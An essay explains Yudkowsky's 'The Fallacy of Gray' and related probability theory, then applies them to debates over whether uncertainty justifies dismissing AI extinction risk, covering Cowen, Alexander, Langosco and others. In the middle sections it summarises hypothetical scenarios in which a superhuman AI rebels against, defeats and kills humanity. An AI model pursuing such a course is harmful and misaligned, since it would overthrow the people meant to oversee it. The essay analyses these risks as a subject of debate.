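# Yudkowsky's "The Fallacy of Gray" and the claim that nobody can know AI risk

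## What does "The Fallacy of Gray" argue?

In the short essay *The Fallacy of Gray*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that nothing is certain, but some claims are still far more certain than others. Yudkowsky writes about human reasoning and co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI. He published the essay on the blog Overcoming Bias on 6 January 2008 and later moved it to the forum LessWrong. The essay does not mention AI, but other people have since used the same reasoning against those who dismiss estimates of AI risk because nobody can know the future.

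Yudkowsky takes for granted that a probability is a degree of belief, expressed as a number between 0 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true). The odds a person would accept on a bet show how strongly they believe a claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) explains the link with a gamble that pays one unit if a claim is true and nothing if it is false. The more likely you think the claim is, the more the gamble is worth to you. Someone who would pay up to 30 cents for a $1 ticket on rain tomorrow has a probability of 0.3 for rain.

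Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches results. When a well-calibrated person gives things a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. People can fall far short of this. In *When Less Confidence Leads to Better Results*, the psychologist Don Moore describes a 1982 test in which Harvard students estimated figures such as the number of eggs produced daily in the United States. For each figure, students gave a range they thought had a 98% chance of containing the right answer. The ranges contained it less than a third of the time.

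### The man who thought there was still a chance

The essay continues from Yudkowsky's previous one, *But There's Still a Chance, Right?*, which recounts a conversation with a man who did not believe in evolution. Yudkowsky told him that humans and chimpanzees share 98% of their DNA, and the man suggested that this might be a coincidence. Yudkowsky put the odds against that at something like 2 to the power of 750 million to one, a number about 226 million digits long. The man replied that there was still a chance.

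Yudkowsky was interested in where the man had drawn the line. The man would apparently have had to give up his belief if an argument had shown it to be impossible, but he felt free to keep it because the argument left it a chance, however small. Yudkowsky asks why the line should fall there, since a person who means to disregard the evidence anyway could disregard a proof just as easily. He then applies the lesson to cases where nobody looks silly. If people may not ignore a likelihood of one in a googol (a 1 followed by a hundred zeros) just because they want to, they may not ignore a likelihood of 0.9 for that reason either. He treats the thought "you can't prove me wrong" as the warning sign.

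He also guesses at why people make this mistake easily. Words and symbols can describe a number that small, but no feeling can match it, so people treat "a very tiny chance" as a chance worth keeping track of. He thinks people buy lottery tickets for the same reason.

Yudkowsky admits weaknesses in his side of the argument. He could not remember where he got the figure, and he concedes that it was badly calibrated, because people who calculate odds of that size against something have surely been wrong more often than once in 2 to the power of 750 million times. He had since lowered even his 98% to 95%.

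The concession matters more than its joking tone suggests, because it brings in model uncertainty, the chance that the reasoning behind an estimate is itself wrong. Suppose that one such calculation in a thousand rests on a mistake, and that in those cases coincidence has a one in a thousand chance of being the right explanation. The probability of coincidence is then about 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, and the original figure adds almost nothing to it. These inputs are invented, but in general, when a calculated probability is very small, the chance of a mistake matters more than the calculated figure. This helps the man little, because his belief is still very improbable and he was proposing to ignore the probability in either case.

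### From the Moon to Gandhi

*The Fallacy of Gray* opens with an exchange from Marc Stiegler's 1988 novel *David's Sling*. A character called the Sophisticate says that the world isn't black and white and that nobody does pure good or pure bad, so no one is better than anyone else. Another character, the Zetet, replies that the Sophisticate mocks the two-colour view of the world but replaces it with a one-colour view.

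Yudkowsky accepts the Sophisticate's premise but rejects the inference drawn from it. Strictly speaking, the claims that the Moon is made of green cheese and that the Sun is mostly hydrogen and helium are both uncertain, but "they are not the same uncertainty." Some grays are nearly white and others nearly black. Even when two shades are neither, he adds, one can still say which is darker.

Yudkowsky then applies this argument beyond factual claims. Gandhi and Stalin were both imperfect, and the remark that everyone is imperfect hides the difference between them. People who say that science is "based on faith too" ignore differences in the same way. Nobody can be certain that the Moon will appear in its expected place tomorrow or that an invisible dragon will cure a child's cancer, but the first expectation extends a pattern that astronomers have already predicted to many decimal places,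 and the second contradicts everything observed so far. Yudkowsky also finds it odd that people make this remark as an accusation, since they usually think well of faith. Even if science were a religion, he argues, we could compare it with other religions by its results, which include putting people on the Moon.

Yudkowsky got the general form of the idea from a passage in Iain M. Banks's novel *The Player of Games*. A character explains that every society imposes some of its values on its members, but some societies try to maximise the effect and others try to minimise it. Yudkowsky drew a rule from this, "That which I cannot eliminate may be well worth reducing." Bloggers had objected to the name of Overcoming Bias because nobody can eliminate bias completely. By this rule, the objection is true but irrelevant, because bias may still be well worth reducing.

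Yudkowsky applies the rule to a disagreement between two economists at George Mason University. Hanson (2007), in *Economist Judgment*, asked how much weight good policy advice should put on economic theory versus intuition. He guessed more than 75%, and said he therefore tried "to mostly just straightforwardly apply economic theory." His colleague Tyler Cowen, who in 2023 made a much-discussed argument about AI's unpredictability, replied that nobody can apply theory straightforwardly, because everyone applies it through personal and cultural filters. Yudkowsky answers that people can try to make the filter thinner or do things that are bound to thicken it, and that someone who tries hard enough to thin it may fairly call the result straightforward.

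A reader commenting on Hanson's post put the dilemma more sharply: Cowen was either making the true but trivial point that some bias always remains, or claiming that nothing can lessen it, which is probably wrong. It isn't clear that Cowen held the second view. At the lunch that prompted the post, Hanson had asked how much of the variation in economists' policy judgments their shared theory explains, and Cowen had suggested about 15%, which suggests he thought of influence as a matter of degree. Yudkowsky's reply fits the sentence he was answering, but that sentence is a weaker example of the fallacy than the man with the chimpanzees.

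### Three errors under one name

The essay doesn't distinguish between mistakes that a person can make separately, and it helps to separate them before applying its argument to a harder subject.

One mistake is to treat all uncertain claims as equally likely. LessWrong's reference page on the term, *Fallacy of Gray*, defines the fallacy as the belief that because nothing is certain, everything is equally uncertain. Suppose someone regards every open question as a toss-up and so accepts an even $1 bet on a claim that has a 1% chance of being true. On average, they win $1 one time in a hundred and lose $1 the other ninety-nine, which is an average loss of 98 cents per bet.

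The policy is also inconsistent. Keynes (1921), in *A Treatise on Probability*, gives the example of a book whose colour you know nothing about. If "the book is red" gets a probability of one half because there is no evidence either way, then so do "the book is black" and "the book is blue". The three probabilities add up to one and a half, even though at most one of the claims can be true. Someone who held those beliefs would pay 50 cents for each of three tickets, one per colour, that pay $1 if the book is that colour, spending $1.50 to get back at most $1.

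A different error is to treat uncertainty as permission to ignore the odds. The man in the anecdote went on believing what he liked because the odds against coincidence were finite. As far as the story goes, he did not dispute those odds or say that coincidence was as likely as common descent. LessWrong's page illustrates its definition with a lottery player who hears that the chance of winning is one in a million and answers that there's still a chance, but this is really a case of the second error. The error does damage at ordinary probabilities too. A homeowner who faces a 10% chance of a $100 repair, and who turns down full cover for $5 because the repair "might not happen", gives up $5 on average. The homeowner may have the probability exactly right but leaves it out of the decision.

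The remaining error occurs in debate. Yudkowsky contrasts a critic who says that a claim is less secure than it looks "because of specific problems X, Y, and Z" with one who only protests that the claim isn't white. Only the first critic gives a reason to change the claim's probability, because the second's protest applies equally to every claim, including the critic's own. Yudkowsky suspects that people who argue this way have accepted their own mistakes and resent anyone who tries to do better. He gives no evidence for this, but the objection fails regardless of motive.

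The name "fallacy of gray" is best kept for the faulty inferences from "no claim is certain" to either "all claims are equally uncertain" or "any uncertain claim may be ignored". In conversation, people often make these inferences simply by protesting that nobody can know. But a critic who identifies an actual fault in an estimate does not commit this fallacy, even if they conclude that the estimate deserves very little trust.

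### What the essay leaves open

Yudkowsky argues that shades of gray differ, but he doesn't explain how to find the shade of a given claim. His examples don't need a method, because everyone already agrees about green cheese and Stalin. For disputed claims, he only advises readers to compare shades. He discusses when to put a number on a belief elsewhere, with some reservations.

Ignorance does not determine the probability either. The usual rule, which Keynes named the Principle of Indifference, is to give alternatives equal probability when you know no reason to prefer one of them. Keynes shows that this rule can contradict itself even when the alternatives look symmetrical. Suppose you know only that the specific volume of a substance (its volume per unit of mass) lies between 1 and 3. By the rule, it is as likely to be below 2 as above. But density is the reciprocal of specific volume,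 so it lies between 1/3 and 1, and by the same rule it is as likely to be below 2/3 as above. A density of 2/3 corresponds to a specific volume of 1.5. The rule therefore puts the halfway point for specific volume at either 2 or 1.5, depending on whether you apply it to specific volume or to density.

The essay also assumes that any two shades can be compared. Keynes disagreed. He held that for some pairs of probabilities, neither is greater and they are not equal. When the barometer is high but the clouds are black, he argued, rain is sometimes neither more likely than not, nor less likely, nor exactly as likely. It is then rational to let caprice decide whether to take an umbrella and "to waste no time on the debate." He also gave the example of three scientific generalisations, where one rests on more experiments, another on experiments with more carefully varied conditions, and the third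 has the wider scope. Keynes thought there was no answer to which of them is the most probable.

Keynes's explanation is that more than one path leads from impossibility to certainty. Two probabilities can be ranked if they lie on the same path, but may not be comparable if they lie on separate ones. He compares this to judging how similar books are. A book bound in red morocco leather is more like one in blue morocco than one in blue calf. But nobody can say whether it is more like the one in blue morocco or one in red calf, because the first differs from it in colour and the second in leather. Yudkowsky's metaphor leaves out such cases, since grays differ only in how dark they are. Keynes holds that we can't generally presume two probabilities can be ranked, and that anyone who ranks them has to show each time that they can be.

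Philosophers now usually express the idea by representing a degree of belief as a range of probabilities. Anna Mahtani gives the example of a person whose degree of belief in one claim runs from 0.1 to 0.4 and in another from 0.01 to 0.05. The person can still rank these claims, because every value in the first range exceeds every value in the second. Claims are harder to rank when their ranges overlap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a well-known example in which an urn holds 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. The probability of drawing red is 1/3, but the probability of drawing blue could be anything from 0 to 2/3, so we can't tell from the evidence whether blue is more likely than red.

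Being unable to compare the chances of red and blue is different from judging them equally likely. If you thought they were exactly equal, adding a cent to the prize for red would be enough to make you bet on red, but if you can't compare them, you may still not know which bet to take.

However, two claims can sometimes be ranked even when their probability ranges overlap. The probability of drawing "red or blue" from the same urn runs from 1/3 to 1, which overlaps with the range for blue alone. But "red or blue" is likelier than blue by exactly 1/3 whatever the urn contains, and the ranges alone don't show this fixed difference.

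It is unclear whether Keynes would have accepted this version of his view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* points out that he thought of probability as a logical relation between evidence and conclusion, not as the strength of anyone's belief. But he held that many probabilities without an exact value still lie between numerical limits. He cites Darwin, who said of a conversation with the geologist Charles Lyell that he thought it no more likely that he was right on nearly all points than that a penny would come up heads twenty times in a row. That caps the probability at about one in a million without giving its exact value.

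So Keynes's view weakens only part of Yudkowsky's argument. Keynes denies that every pair of claims can be ranked by probability, and if he is right, "we can still compare shades" does not hold for every pair. But he does not support the idea that uncertain claims are all equally likely, and his own example of the book is evidence against it. Having a range instead of a single probability also does not justify ignoring a claim. The hardest case is a person who says that their range for some claim runs from 0 to 1. That person has not called the odds equal, but they cannot justify acting as if the probability were close to 0, because their range gives them no more reason to do that than to act as if it were close to 1.

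## How does the argument apply to "nobody knows, so don't worry about AI"?

Tyler Cowen made the best-known argument of this kind about AI. He posted it on his blog Marginal Revolution on 27 March 2023, and the news site The Free Press later reprinted it. Yudkowsky had already criticised Cowen in *The Fallacy of Gray*, for a 2007 reply to Hanson.

### Cowen's case for agnosticism

In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, Cowen (2023) thinks most living Americans have never experienced truly radical technological change, and that AI is about to bring it. He says that when earlier changes of this size began, hardly anyone had any idea where they would lead. The printing press helped cause the scientific and industrial revolutions, but it also spread the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao. The fossil fuel era surprised people just as much. Cowen grants that people can imperfectly forecast the short-term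 effects of such technologies, but he says nobody, including Yudkowsky and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, is good at forecasting the medium or long term.

He concludes that the right attitude is "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario as fairly unlikely. Extinction from AI is a distant possibility, but so is every other future anyone might imagine. Showing that it is possible therefore should not impress anyone very much.

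Cowen also explains why people who think about AI risk for a long time tend to become gloomier. Destroying things is easier than creating them, so a story in which everything ends is easy to tell, while one in which a complicated society adapts has too many parts to tell convincingly. Someone who reasons about the future from scratch will therefore find disaster more and more persuasive without learning anything new. Cowen calls this an "illusion of predictability". This is his best point, because it identifies a specific fault in how some people reach their estimates. It gives a reason to lower those estimates, but he doesn't say by how much.

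Cowen's agnosticism can draw on a long empiricist tradition. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume held that people learn what causes what only from experience, not from reasoning alone. Nobody has experience of an AI that is more capable than humans at everything, so a follower of Hume would give little weight to a long chain of argument about what such an AI would do, and more to experiments on existing systems. The economist Friedrich Hayek, whom Cowen invokes, argued that the knowledge a society depends on is scattered among millions of people. If so, no forecaster can collect enough of it to predict how the society will develop. These are equally good reasons to distrust confident predictions of doom and confident predictions of safety, since nobody has experience of a superhuman AI turning out badly or well.

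Cowen also makes a practical argument. He imagines a critic asking whether he would board a plane with radical uncertainty about whether it could land, and he answers that staying on the ground isn't an option. He thinks the stable period Americans have enjoyed is ending anyway, so the question is whether they get something in return. He argues that AI could help with other existential risks and that a pause might give China the lead. He supports work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and has funded some of it. In a podcast interview that he shared in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), he added that the worriers are too willing to give the state more power to reduce a risk that is far from certain.

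This practical argument doesn't commit the fallacy of gray, because it compares the risks of going ahead with the risks of holding back. However, it relies on forecasts of the kind Cowen says nobody can make. He expects AI to do considerably more good than harm and to prolong American dominance. If nobody can foresee the medium-term effects of a radical technology, nobody can foresee those either. And if Cowen can make rough judgments about the benefits of AI, other people can do the same for its dangers.

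### The safe uncertainty fallacy

The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* on Astral Codex Ten. The "safe uncertainty fallacy" is his name for inferring "it'll be fine" from "we have no idea what will happen".

The safe uncertainty fallacy, treating uncertainty as permission to ignore a danger, is a form of the fallacy of gray. Cowen comes closer to treating all uncertain claims as equally likely when he remarks that AI extinction is on a par with other distant possibilities. But the 2008 essay and this debate are linked by shared reasoning, not by citation. Alexander doesn't mention *The Fallacy of Gray*, and LessWrong's page on the fallacy doesn't mention AI risk.

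Alexander says he had trouble finding a strong version of Cowen's argument, so he tries three readings of it. He tests them on an imaginary case in which astronomers spot a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. Nobody would have any idea what was about to happen, but few would conclude there was nothing to worry about.

On one reading, Cowen is relying on a base rate, which is how often something has happened in a set of past cases (the reference class). Things that could kill all of humanity almost never do, so without a strong argument to the contrary we should assume that AI won't. Alexander answers that no alien starship has ever approached Earth and nobody has ever built an AI smarter than humans, so neither event has an obvious base rate. Someone could point to a hundred major inventions since the start of agriculture, none of which killed everyone, and get a risk of about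 0%. Someone else could point to about a dozen occasions when a more intelligent human species replaced an earlier one, and get about 100%. People on LessWrong call this exchange "reference class tennis". Neither class fits AI well, because early humans didn't design their successors and inventions like the printing press don't pursue goals. Choosing between the classes takes an argument about what AI is like, and we can't get that argument from our uncertainty.

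Cowen might instead mean that extinction is only one of many possible futures. If there are a hundred, its chance would be 1%. Alexander makes the same calculation for the starship. The aliens might want to study us, convert us to their religion, buy uranium or settle on Venus, and by listing enough possibilities he could get the chance that they kill everyone below 0.5%. The calculation works only if the scenarios are equally likely and equally specific, which they may not be. It also treats extinction as a single future, when many different futures could end in it. Suppose there were a hundred equally likely futures and people died out in 30 of them. Extinction would then have a probability of 30%, even though each future had a probability of only 1%.

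The last reading is that a danger counts as zero until somebody proves it. Alexander compares this with early 2020, when, as he tells it, doctors said there was no evidence that the new coronavirus spread between people. Nobody had yet studied the question, so there was no evidence that it couldn't spread either.

Alexander estimated a 33% chance that AI causes human extinction, and he challenged Cowen to put a number on "distant possibility." He thought the phrase let Cowen avoid calling the risk zero while still telling people not to worry. This is a fair complaint about the phrase, but Alexander's post leaves out Cowen's answer about the plane and his support for alignment research. Cowen was saying both that nobody can foresee the risk and that it is worth taking.

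### Does total ignorance mean 50%?

Alexander ends by proposing that if you are totally uncertain about a statement, such as "bloxors are greeblic", you should give it a probability of 50%. Anyone who gives a different figure, he says, can't rely on uncertainty alone and has to make a specific case for it.

The rule has the same problem as Keynes's book of unknown colour, since it would give three mutually exclusive properties 50% each, or 150% in total. Alexander could rightly reply that someone who knows the properties are mutually exclusive isn't totally ignorant, but people know at least that much about the outcomes of AI. If they divide the future into "extinction" and "survival" and give each an equal share, extinction is 50% likely. If they split survival into "humans stay in control" and "humans lose control but live", extinction drops to a third, and with ten kinds of survival it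 drops to one in eleven. The default depends on how somebody divides the options, which is the fault Alexander had just found in counting scenarios.

Neither his reply to Cowen nor his 33% estimate depends on the rule. The reply requires only that ignorance alone doesn't make a danger improbable, and he says he reached the estimate by thinking about the question at length.

### Which way does uncertainty push?

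People usually have some argument about AI and some doubt about whether it is right. Langosco (2023) asks how that doubt should affect an estimate of p(doom) in *Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well*, posted to the Effective Altruism Forum on 5 June 2023. Definitions of p(doom) vary, and Langosco uses it to mean the probability that artificial general intelligence (AGI) takes over or drives humanity extinct. AGI is, roughly, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

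Langosco imagines a conversation between Alice and Bob. Alice gives a high p(doom) because every plausible scenario she knows of ends badly. Bob replies that people are bad at predicting new technologies, so her figure should be much lower. Langosco had heard this reply used to bring 10% down to 0.5%, and also to bring 90% down to 10%. A similar dialogue in *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* ends with one speaker telling the other that nobody can forecast so well, and both getting frustrated. (Knightian uncertainty is the kind to which people can't attach probabilities.)

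According to Langosco, Alice and Bob may disagree about what happens when plans go wrong, rather than about how uncertain the future is. Commercial aviation is a "default-success" case, because an accident usually takes several failures at once, such as bad weather, a communication problem and a pilot who skips part of a checklist. A new computer program is a "default-failure" case, because it usually crashes the first time, and fixing one bug leaves others that can each crash it again. Not fully understanding the program gives a programmer no reason to be more confident that it will work. Similarly, Langosco argues, a head of security who thinks a company's system is insecure would not be reassured to hear that they don't completely understand it.

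A short formula shows where the disagreement lies:

P = P(model right) × p1 + P(model wrong) × p2

Here p1 is the risk if Alice's model of AI is right, and p2 is the risk if it is wrong. Suppose she is 80% confident in the model, and it predicts a 95% risk. If the risk is 2% when the model is wrong, the total risk is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.02, or about 76%. If the risk is 90% when the model is wrong, the total is 94%. Alice is equally unsure of her model in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from p2.

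Doubt about the model also can't lower the total as far as Bob may hope. Even if p2 is zero, someone who trusts this model only 20% has a total of 19%. To get below 1%, they would have to trust it about 1% or less, and saying that predictions are hard doesn't justify such an exact judgment. The formula can also raise low estimates. An optimist who has 80% trust in a model that gives a 1% risk, and who thinks the risk is 20% if that model is wrong, should estimate a total risk of nearly 5%.

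Langosco sketches how a pessimist might use model uncertainty. The pessimist's model puts the risk at 99%, but the pessimist thinks the model is almost certainly wrong in some way. The pessimist expects most surprises to make things worse, but gives a 10% chance to helpful ones, such as strict regulation or faster progress on safety, and so settles on 90%. If we read "almost certainly wrong" as 10% trust in the model, the formula requires p2, the risk if the model is wrong, to be 89%. Nearly nine-tenths of the final estimate would then come from what the pessimist expects if the model is wrong.

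So p2 is the figure to argue about. One commenter on Langosco's post wrote, "I don't see how you get default failure without a model." To expect disaster even if your model is wrong, you need some other reason to think that most kinds of AI are dangerous, and sceptics dispute that they are. Another commenter compared the situation to worrying about a huge bomb made from a hypothetical chemical. The doubt is about whether anyone can make the chemical and whether it would react at all, not about whether the bomb would be easy to defuse.

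The objection is good because Alice's model could be wrong in very different ways. If it's wrong because nobody manages to build an AI that powerful, the risk is close to zero. If it's wrong only about the AI's goals, the risk could still be high. In the example above, suppose these two possibilities are equally likely and carry risks of 0% and 90%. Then p2 is 45% and the total is 85%. Langosco told another critic that the post hadn't tried to show that AI is a default-failure case.

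That critic, who comments under the name titotal, wanted the uncertainty divided among the steps that lead to disaster. Someone has to develop highly intelligent AI, and the AI has to rebel, defeat humanity, and then decide to kill or enslave everyone. A 90% chance of disaster requires about 97% confidence in each step, given the steps before it. Langosco objected at first that the steps aren't independent, but accepted the calculation once titotal explained that each probability was conditional on the earlier steps. They still disagreed about which step was weakest. Langosco was least sure that anyone would build far-superhuman AI in the next 30 years or so, while titotal thought it very unlikely that AI could defeat humanity.

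This calculation is a stronger argument against an estimate of 90% than against worrying. At 80% confidence per step, the total is 41%, and at 50% it is about 6%. The total can be much lower if some steps are very unlikely. Bates's essay *'Dissolving' AI Risk* models uncertainty about each step across several orders of magnitude, and its best estimate of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI is about 1.6%.

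Another commenter defended a low default estimate of AI risk on the grounds that nearly all technologies developed for profit turn out to be somewhere between acceptable and very good. The commenter added that companies have a strong commercial reason to make AI useful, and therefore to make it safe. Unlike "nobody knows", this argument gives a reason for choosing a reference class. Its weakness is that customers don't notice every danger. Leaded petrol, which the commenter named as an exception, sold well for decades while it poisoned people.

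### Easy calls and hard calls

Yudkowsky agrees that nobody knows some of the things people most want to know about AI. In 2025, he and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that everyone will die if anyone builds AI far smarter than humans with anything like current methods. They distinguish "easy calls" about the future from "hard calls", and they say that predicting when dangerous AI will arrive is a hard call.

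In *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares compare themselves to the physicist Leo Szilard. In 1939 Szilard could warn the United States about nuclear weapons, but he couldn't have said that the first one would be ready to test in six years. Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody knows whether smarter-than-human AI is close or far away, but that not knowing when it will come is different from knowing that it is a long way off. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the community's estimate for the first "truly general AI" moved from 2049 to 2037 to 2033 between 2021 and 2023. Yudkowsky and Soares treat the uncertainty as a reason to act early, since a clear warning may never come.

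They also accept part of Cowen's point about specific scenarios. The book includes a story about how AI might destroy humanity, but they say in *Resources for Part II* that it isn't a prediction, because any particular path becomes very unlikely after a few plausible choices. They argue, though, that an outcome can be easier to predict than the path to it when many paths lead to the same place. We can easily predict that a marble rolling around a bathtub will end up at the drain, even though nobody can predict its route.

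The prediction about the marble is easy because everyone has seen things roll downhill, but nobody has watched a civilisation build a superhuman AI. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore have to argue that the paths converge, and an argument can have weak steps. In an earlier post, *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*, Yudkowsky wrote that the future is hard to predict and that propositions which seem "forced" should be relatively rare.

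Reviewers of the book doubted that this was one of them. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* accepts that an AI with long-term goals and abilities far beyond ours could destroy humanity if it didn't care about us. But the reviewer thinks the book barely argues for two premises it needs. One is that nobody can soon build a superintelligent AI that answers questions honestly without also giving it long-term goals. The other is that waiting for more warning signs makes no sense. Both before and after reading the book, the reviewer was uncertain whether people could shape an AI's wants well enough to survive. A Lawfare review also called the book's central thesis unproven.

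So extinction is an easy call only for someone who already accepts the premises. The date is hard for anyone to predict, but the premises are also hard to judge, and the book's confidence depends on them. Critics can doubt those premises without agreeing with Cowen. The reviewer at The Argument still thought it outrageous that companies were trying to build superintelligence at all, since nobody could show that it would be safe.

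### "Nobody knows" in 2026

The argument became common again in September 2026, after employees of leading AI companies warned publicly that AI might kill everyone. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance above 10% within the next decade. In *AI's "No Fate" Future*, Siegler (2026) responded that "no one actually knows" and suggested that this might comfort readers frightened by the warnings. He also wrote that many of the people giving the warnings had believed in such dangers long before they joined the companies, and that the possible outcomes were nearly infinite.

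The point about prior beliefs is a reason to give the warnings less weight. The point about the range of outcomes is Alexander's scenario-counting again, and it is reassuring only if few of those outcomes are disasters. Siegler says the employees may be right and asks whether the risk is worth taking, so he isn't claiming that things will be fine. He interprets support for a pause from Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, as an admission that nobody knows where AI is heading. He therefore uses the same ignorance as a reason both to calm down and to stop.

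In *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, Chappell (2026) says he often can't tell whether philosophers who confidently dismiss AI risk think it is negligible or think people should ignore it even though it isn't. "Nobody knows" supports neither position, because it gives no reason to think the chance is tiny, and a chance that isn't tiny matters when the possible loss is so large. Chappell concludes that uncertainty with such high stakes calls for caution and research.

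Other critics objected to the numbers rather than the worry. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, complained that p(doom) figures aren't based on data. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quoted the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who had called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate. Harford agreed with the second remark, but he still wanted serious discussion of how to stop AI from killing everyone. He doubted that exchanging p(doom) figures was a good way to start it.

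## Does rejecting "nobody knows" oblige anyone to give a number?

Whether someone can share Harford's doubts about the figures and still reject "nobody knows" depends on why it is wrong to treat all uncertain claims alike. Doing so doesn't necessarily make a person badly calibrated, though that is the obvious objection.

### What calibration leaves out

Suppose half the claims on a list are true, and a forecaster gives every claim a 50% chance of being true. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone tell which claims are true. Another forecaster gives each claim either 90% or 10% and is on the right side of 50% nine times in ten. This forecaster is equally well calibrated but can also tell most of the true claims from the false ones.

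A scoring rule measures the difference by marking each forecast once the outcome is known. The Brier score is the average squared gap between forecasts and outcomes, where an outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. The 50% forecaster is always 0.5 away and scores 0.25. The other forecaster is 0.1 away nine times in ten and 0.9 away the rest of the time, and scores 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81, or 0.09.

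The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. In base 2, with the sign reversed so that lower is again better, the 50% forecaster scores 1 and the other about 0.47. The two rules differ most on rare events. Suppose something happens that one person had given a 1% chance and another 0.01%. Their Brier scores are nearly the same (0.98 and just under 1), but their logarithmic scores are 6.6 and 13.3, and anyone who had given the event no chance gets an infinitely bad score.

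Under both rules, forecasters do best on average by stating the probability they believe. If you believe p but state q, your expected Brier score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), which is lowest when q equals p. Forecasts don't score better just for being bold. Someone who says 90% or 10% but leans the right way only half the time scores 0.41, which is worse than the 0.25 they would get by always saying 50%.

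Treating all claims alike reduces accuracy only for people who could have told the claims apart. Scoring rules apply only to people who have already stated a probability, so they don't show that anyone has to state one.

### Apples on an unseen tree

In 2006 Yudkowsky argued that people have probabilities whether they state them or not. He published an edited transcript of an instant-messenger conversation with a friend about the phrase "I don't know." The friend thought the phrase was sometimes better than a best guess, and asked how many apples were on a tree outside that neither of them had seen. Yudkowsky answered, "10 to 1000." He said he would gladly risk a dollar to win a million if there were fewer than 20 apples, so he must be giving that a significant probability.

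Accepting the bet shows only that his probability is above about one in a million, which is less than he concluded from it. Narrowing that down would take more bets at other odds. He also didn't say how confident he was in the range. When a commenter pointed out that zero was a safer lower limit than 10, he said he had been assuming an apple tree in bloom.

His argument about action is stronger. People who say they don't know whether cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later) works still either sign up or don't, and he expected most wouldn't. If an employee tells the boss "I don't know," the boss still makes a plan, but without the employee's information. Yudkowsky thought people mostly used the phrase as cover for doing whatever they felt like. He called it "always something to say, not to think," though he accepted saying it to stay out of trouble or to avoid misleading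 a listener who would mistake a guess for knowledge.

A reader asked whether a probability of 1/6 for ancient life on Mars was the same as 1/6 for a roll of a die. Yudkowsky replied that you would bet at the same odds on both, but that the bare number leaves out information, such as how easily new evidence would change your mind. Another commenter, who traded on markets, answered that traders can convey some of this through their prices. The commenter would buy a $100 ticket on Hillary Clinton winning the 2008 election at $23 and sell it at $29, but would buy a ticket on someone recovering from cryonic suspension by 2040 at $8 and sell it at $44. Other people could tell from the wider gap that the commenter was less sure of the right odds.

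*Unknown unknowns* makes the same suggestion, with prices of 49 and 51 for a coin toss, but almost nothing and 85 for reviving a frozen person. It also mentions trading costs and the danger that the other side knows more than you do. These widen the gap too, so the gap isn't a pure measure of uncertainty.

In *Bayesian Mindset*, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, uses such prices to turn a hunch into a range. He imagines a ticket that pays $100 if fully self-driving cars are on sale by 2030. He wouldn't pay $80 for it or sell it for $20, so his probability is between 20% and 80%, and if he had to name one figure he might say 50%. A range like this is vague, but people learn more from it than from "I don't know".

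### One in a thousand times one in a thousand

In July 2008, Yudkowsky advised most people not to make up probabilities. His rule was "Numbers should come from numbers." In *When (Not) to Use Probabilities*, he compares reasoning under uncertainty to catching a ball. The laws of probability apply to the ball's flight, but a player who tries to calculate where it will land will probably drop it. A gut feeling may also work better left as a feeling, and calling it "one in a thousand" doesn't mean such things will happen once in a thousand times. He had conceded this about his own DNA odds earlier that year.

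His example was the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, which some people feared might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. A speaker at a conference on global catastrophes had put the chance of an error in the physicists' safety case at 1 in 1,000 or more, and the chance of disaster given an error at 1 in 1,000 or more. Multiplied together, these make at least one in a million. Yudkowsky wouldn't have objected if the speaker had said only that the papers might be wrong and that nobody could be sure what would happen then. He objected to the numbers, for three reasons:

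- They gave shaky reasoning an undue air of authority.
- They drew attention away from the general rule, which was to ban any physics experiment whose safety case isn't absolutely certain. People who discussed that rule would think of more past cases and more consequences.
- They suggested that another physics paper could change the answer, when the speaker could say of any paper that it might be wrong.

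He suspected that the speaker would have produced the same figures whatever physicists had published, and gave this a probability of 75%.

Yudkowsky doesn't name the speaker, but Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg published a very similar argument that October in *Probing the Improbable* (2008). They apply the formula that the previous section used for Alice's model of AI to an imaginary report, not to the collider. The report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but the same two guesses raise it to just over one in a million.

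They have some evidence of how likely a flaw is. One statistical study estimated that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones. An earlier collider in the United States had been running for five years when two researchers found a gap in its safety case. Yet according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider, spoke of a chance of disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰. Nobody's reasoning is reliable enough to support a probability that low.

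Ord and colleagues also answer the complaint that no paper could ever remove the doubt. They say a new argument can shrink the doubt if it doesn't depend on the old one. Mangano's analysis gives two such arguments. The first is that any black holes would evaporate. The second is that if they didn't, and could eat the Earth quickly, cosmic rays would long ago have made similar ones that destroyed dense stars. If each argument had an independent one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both were flawed would be one in a million.

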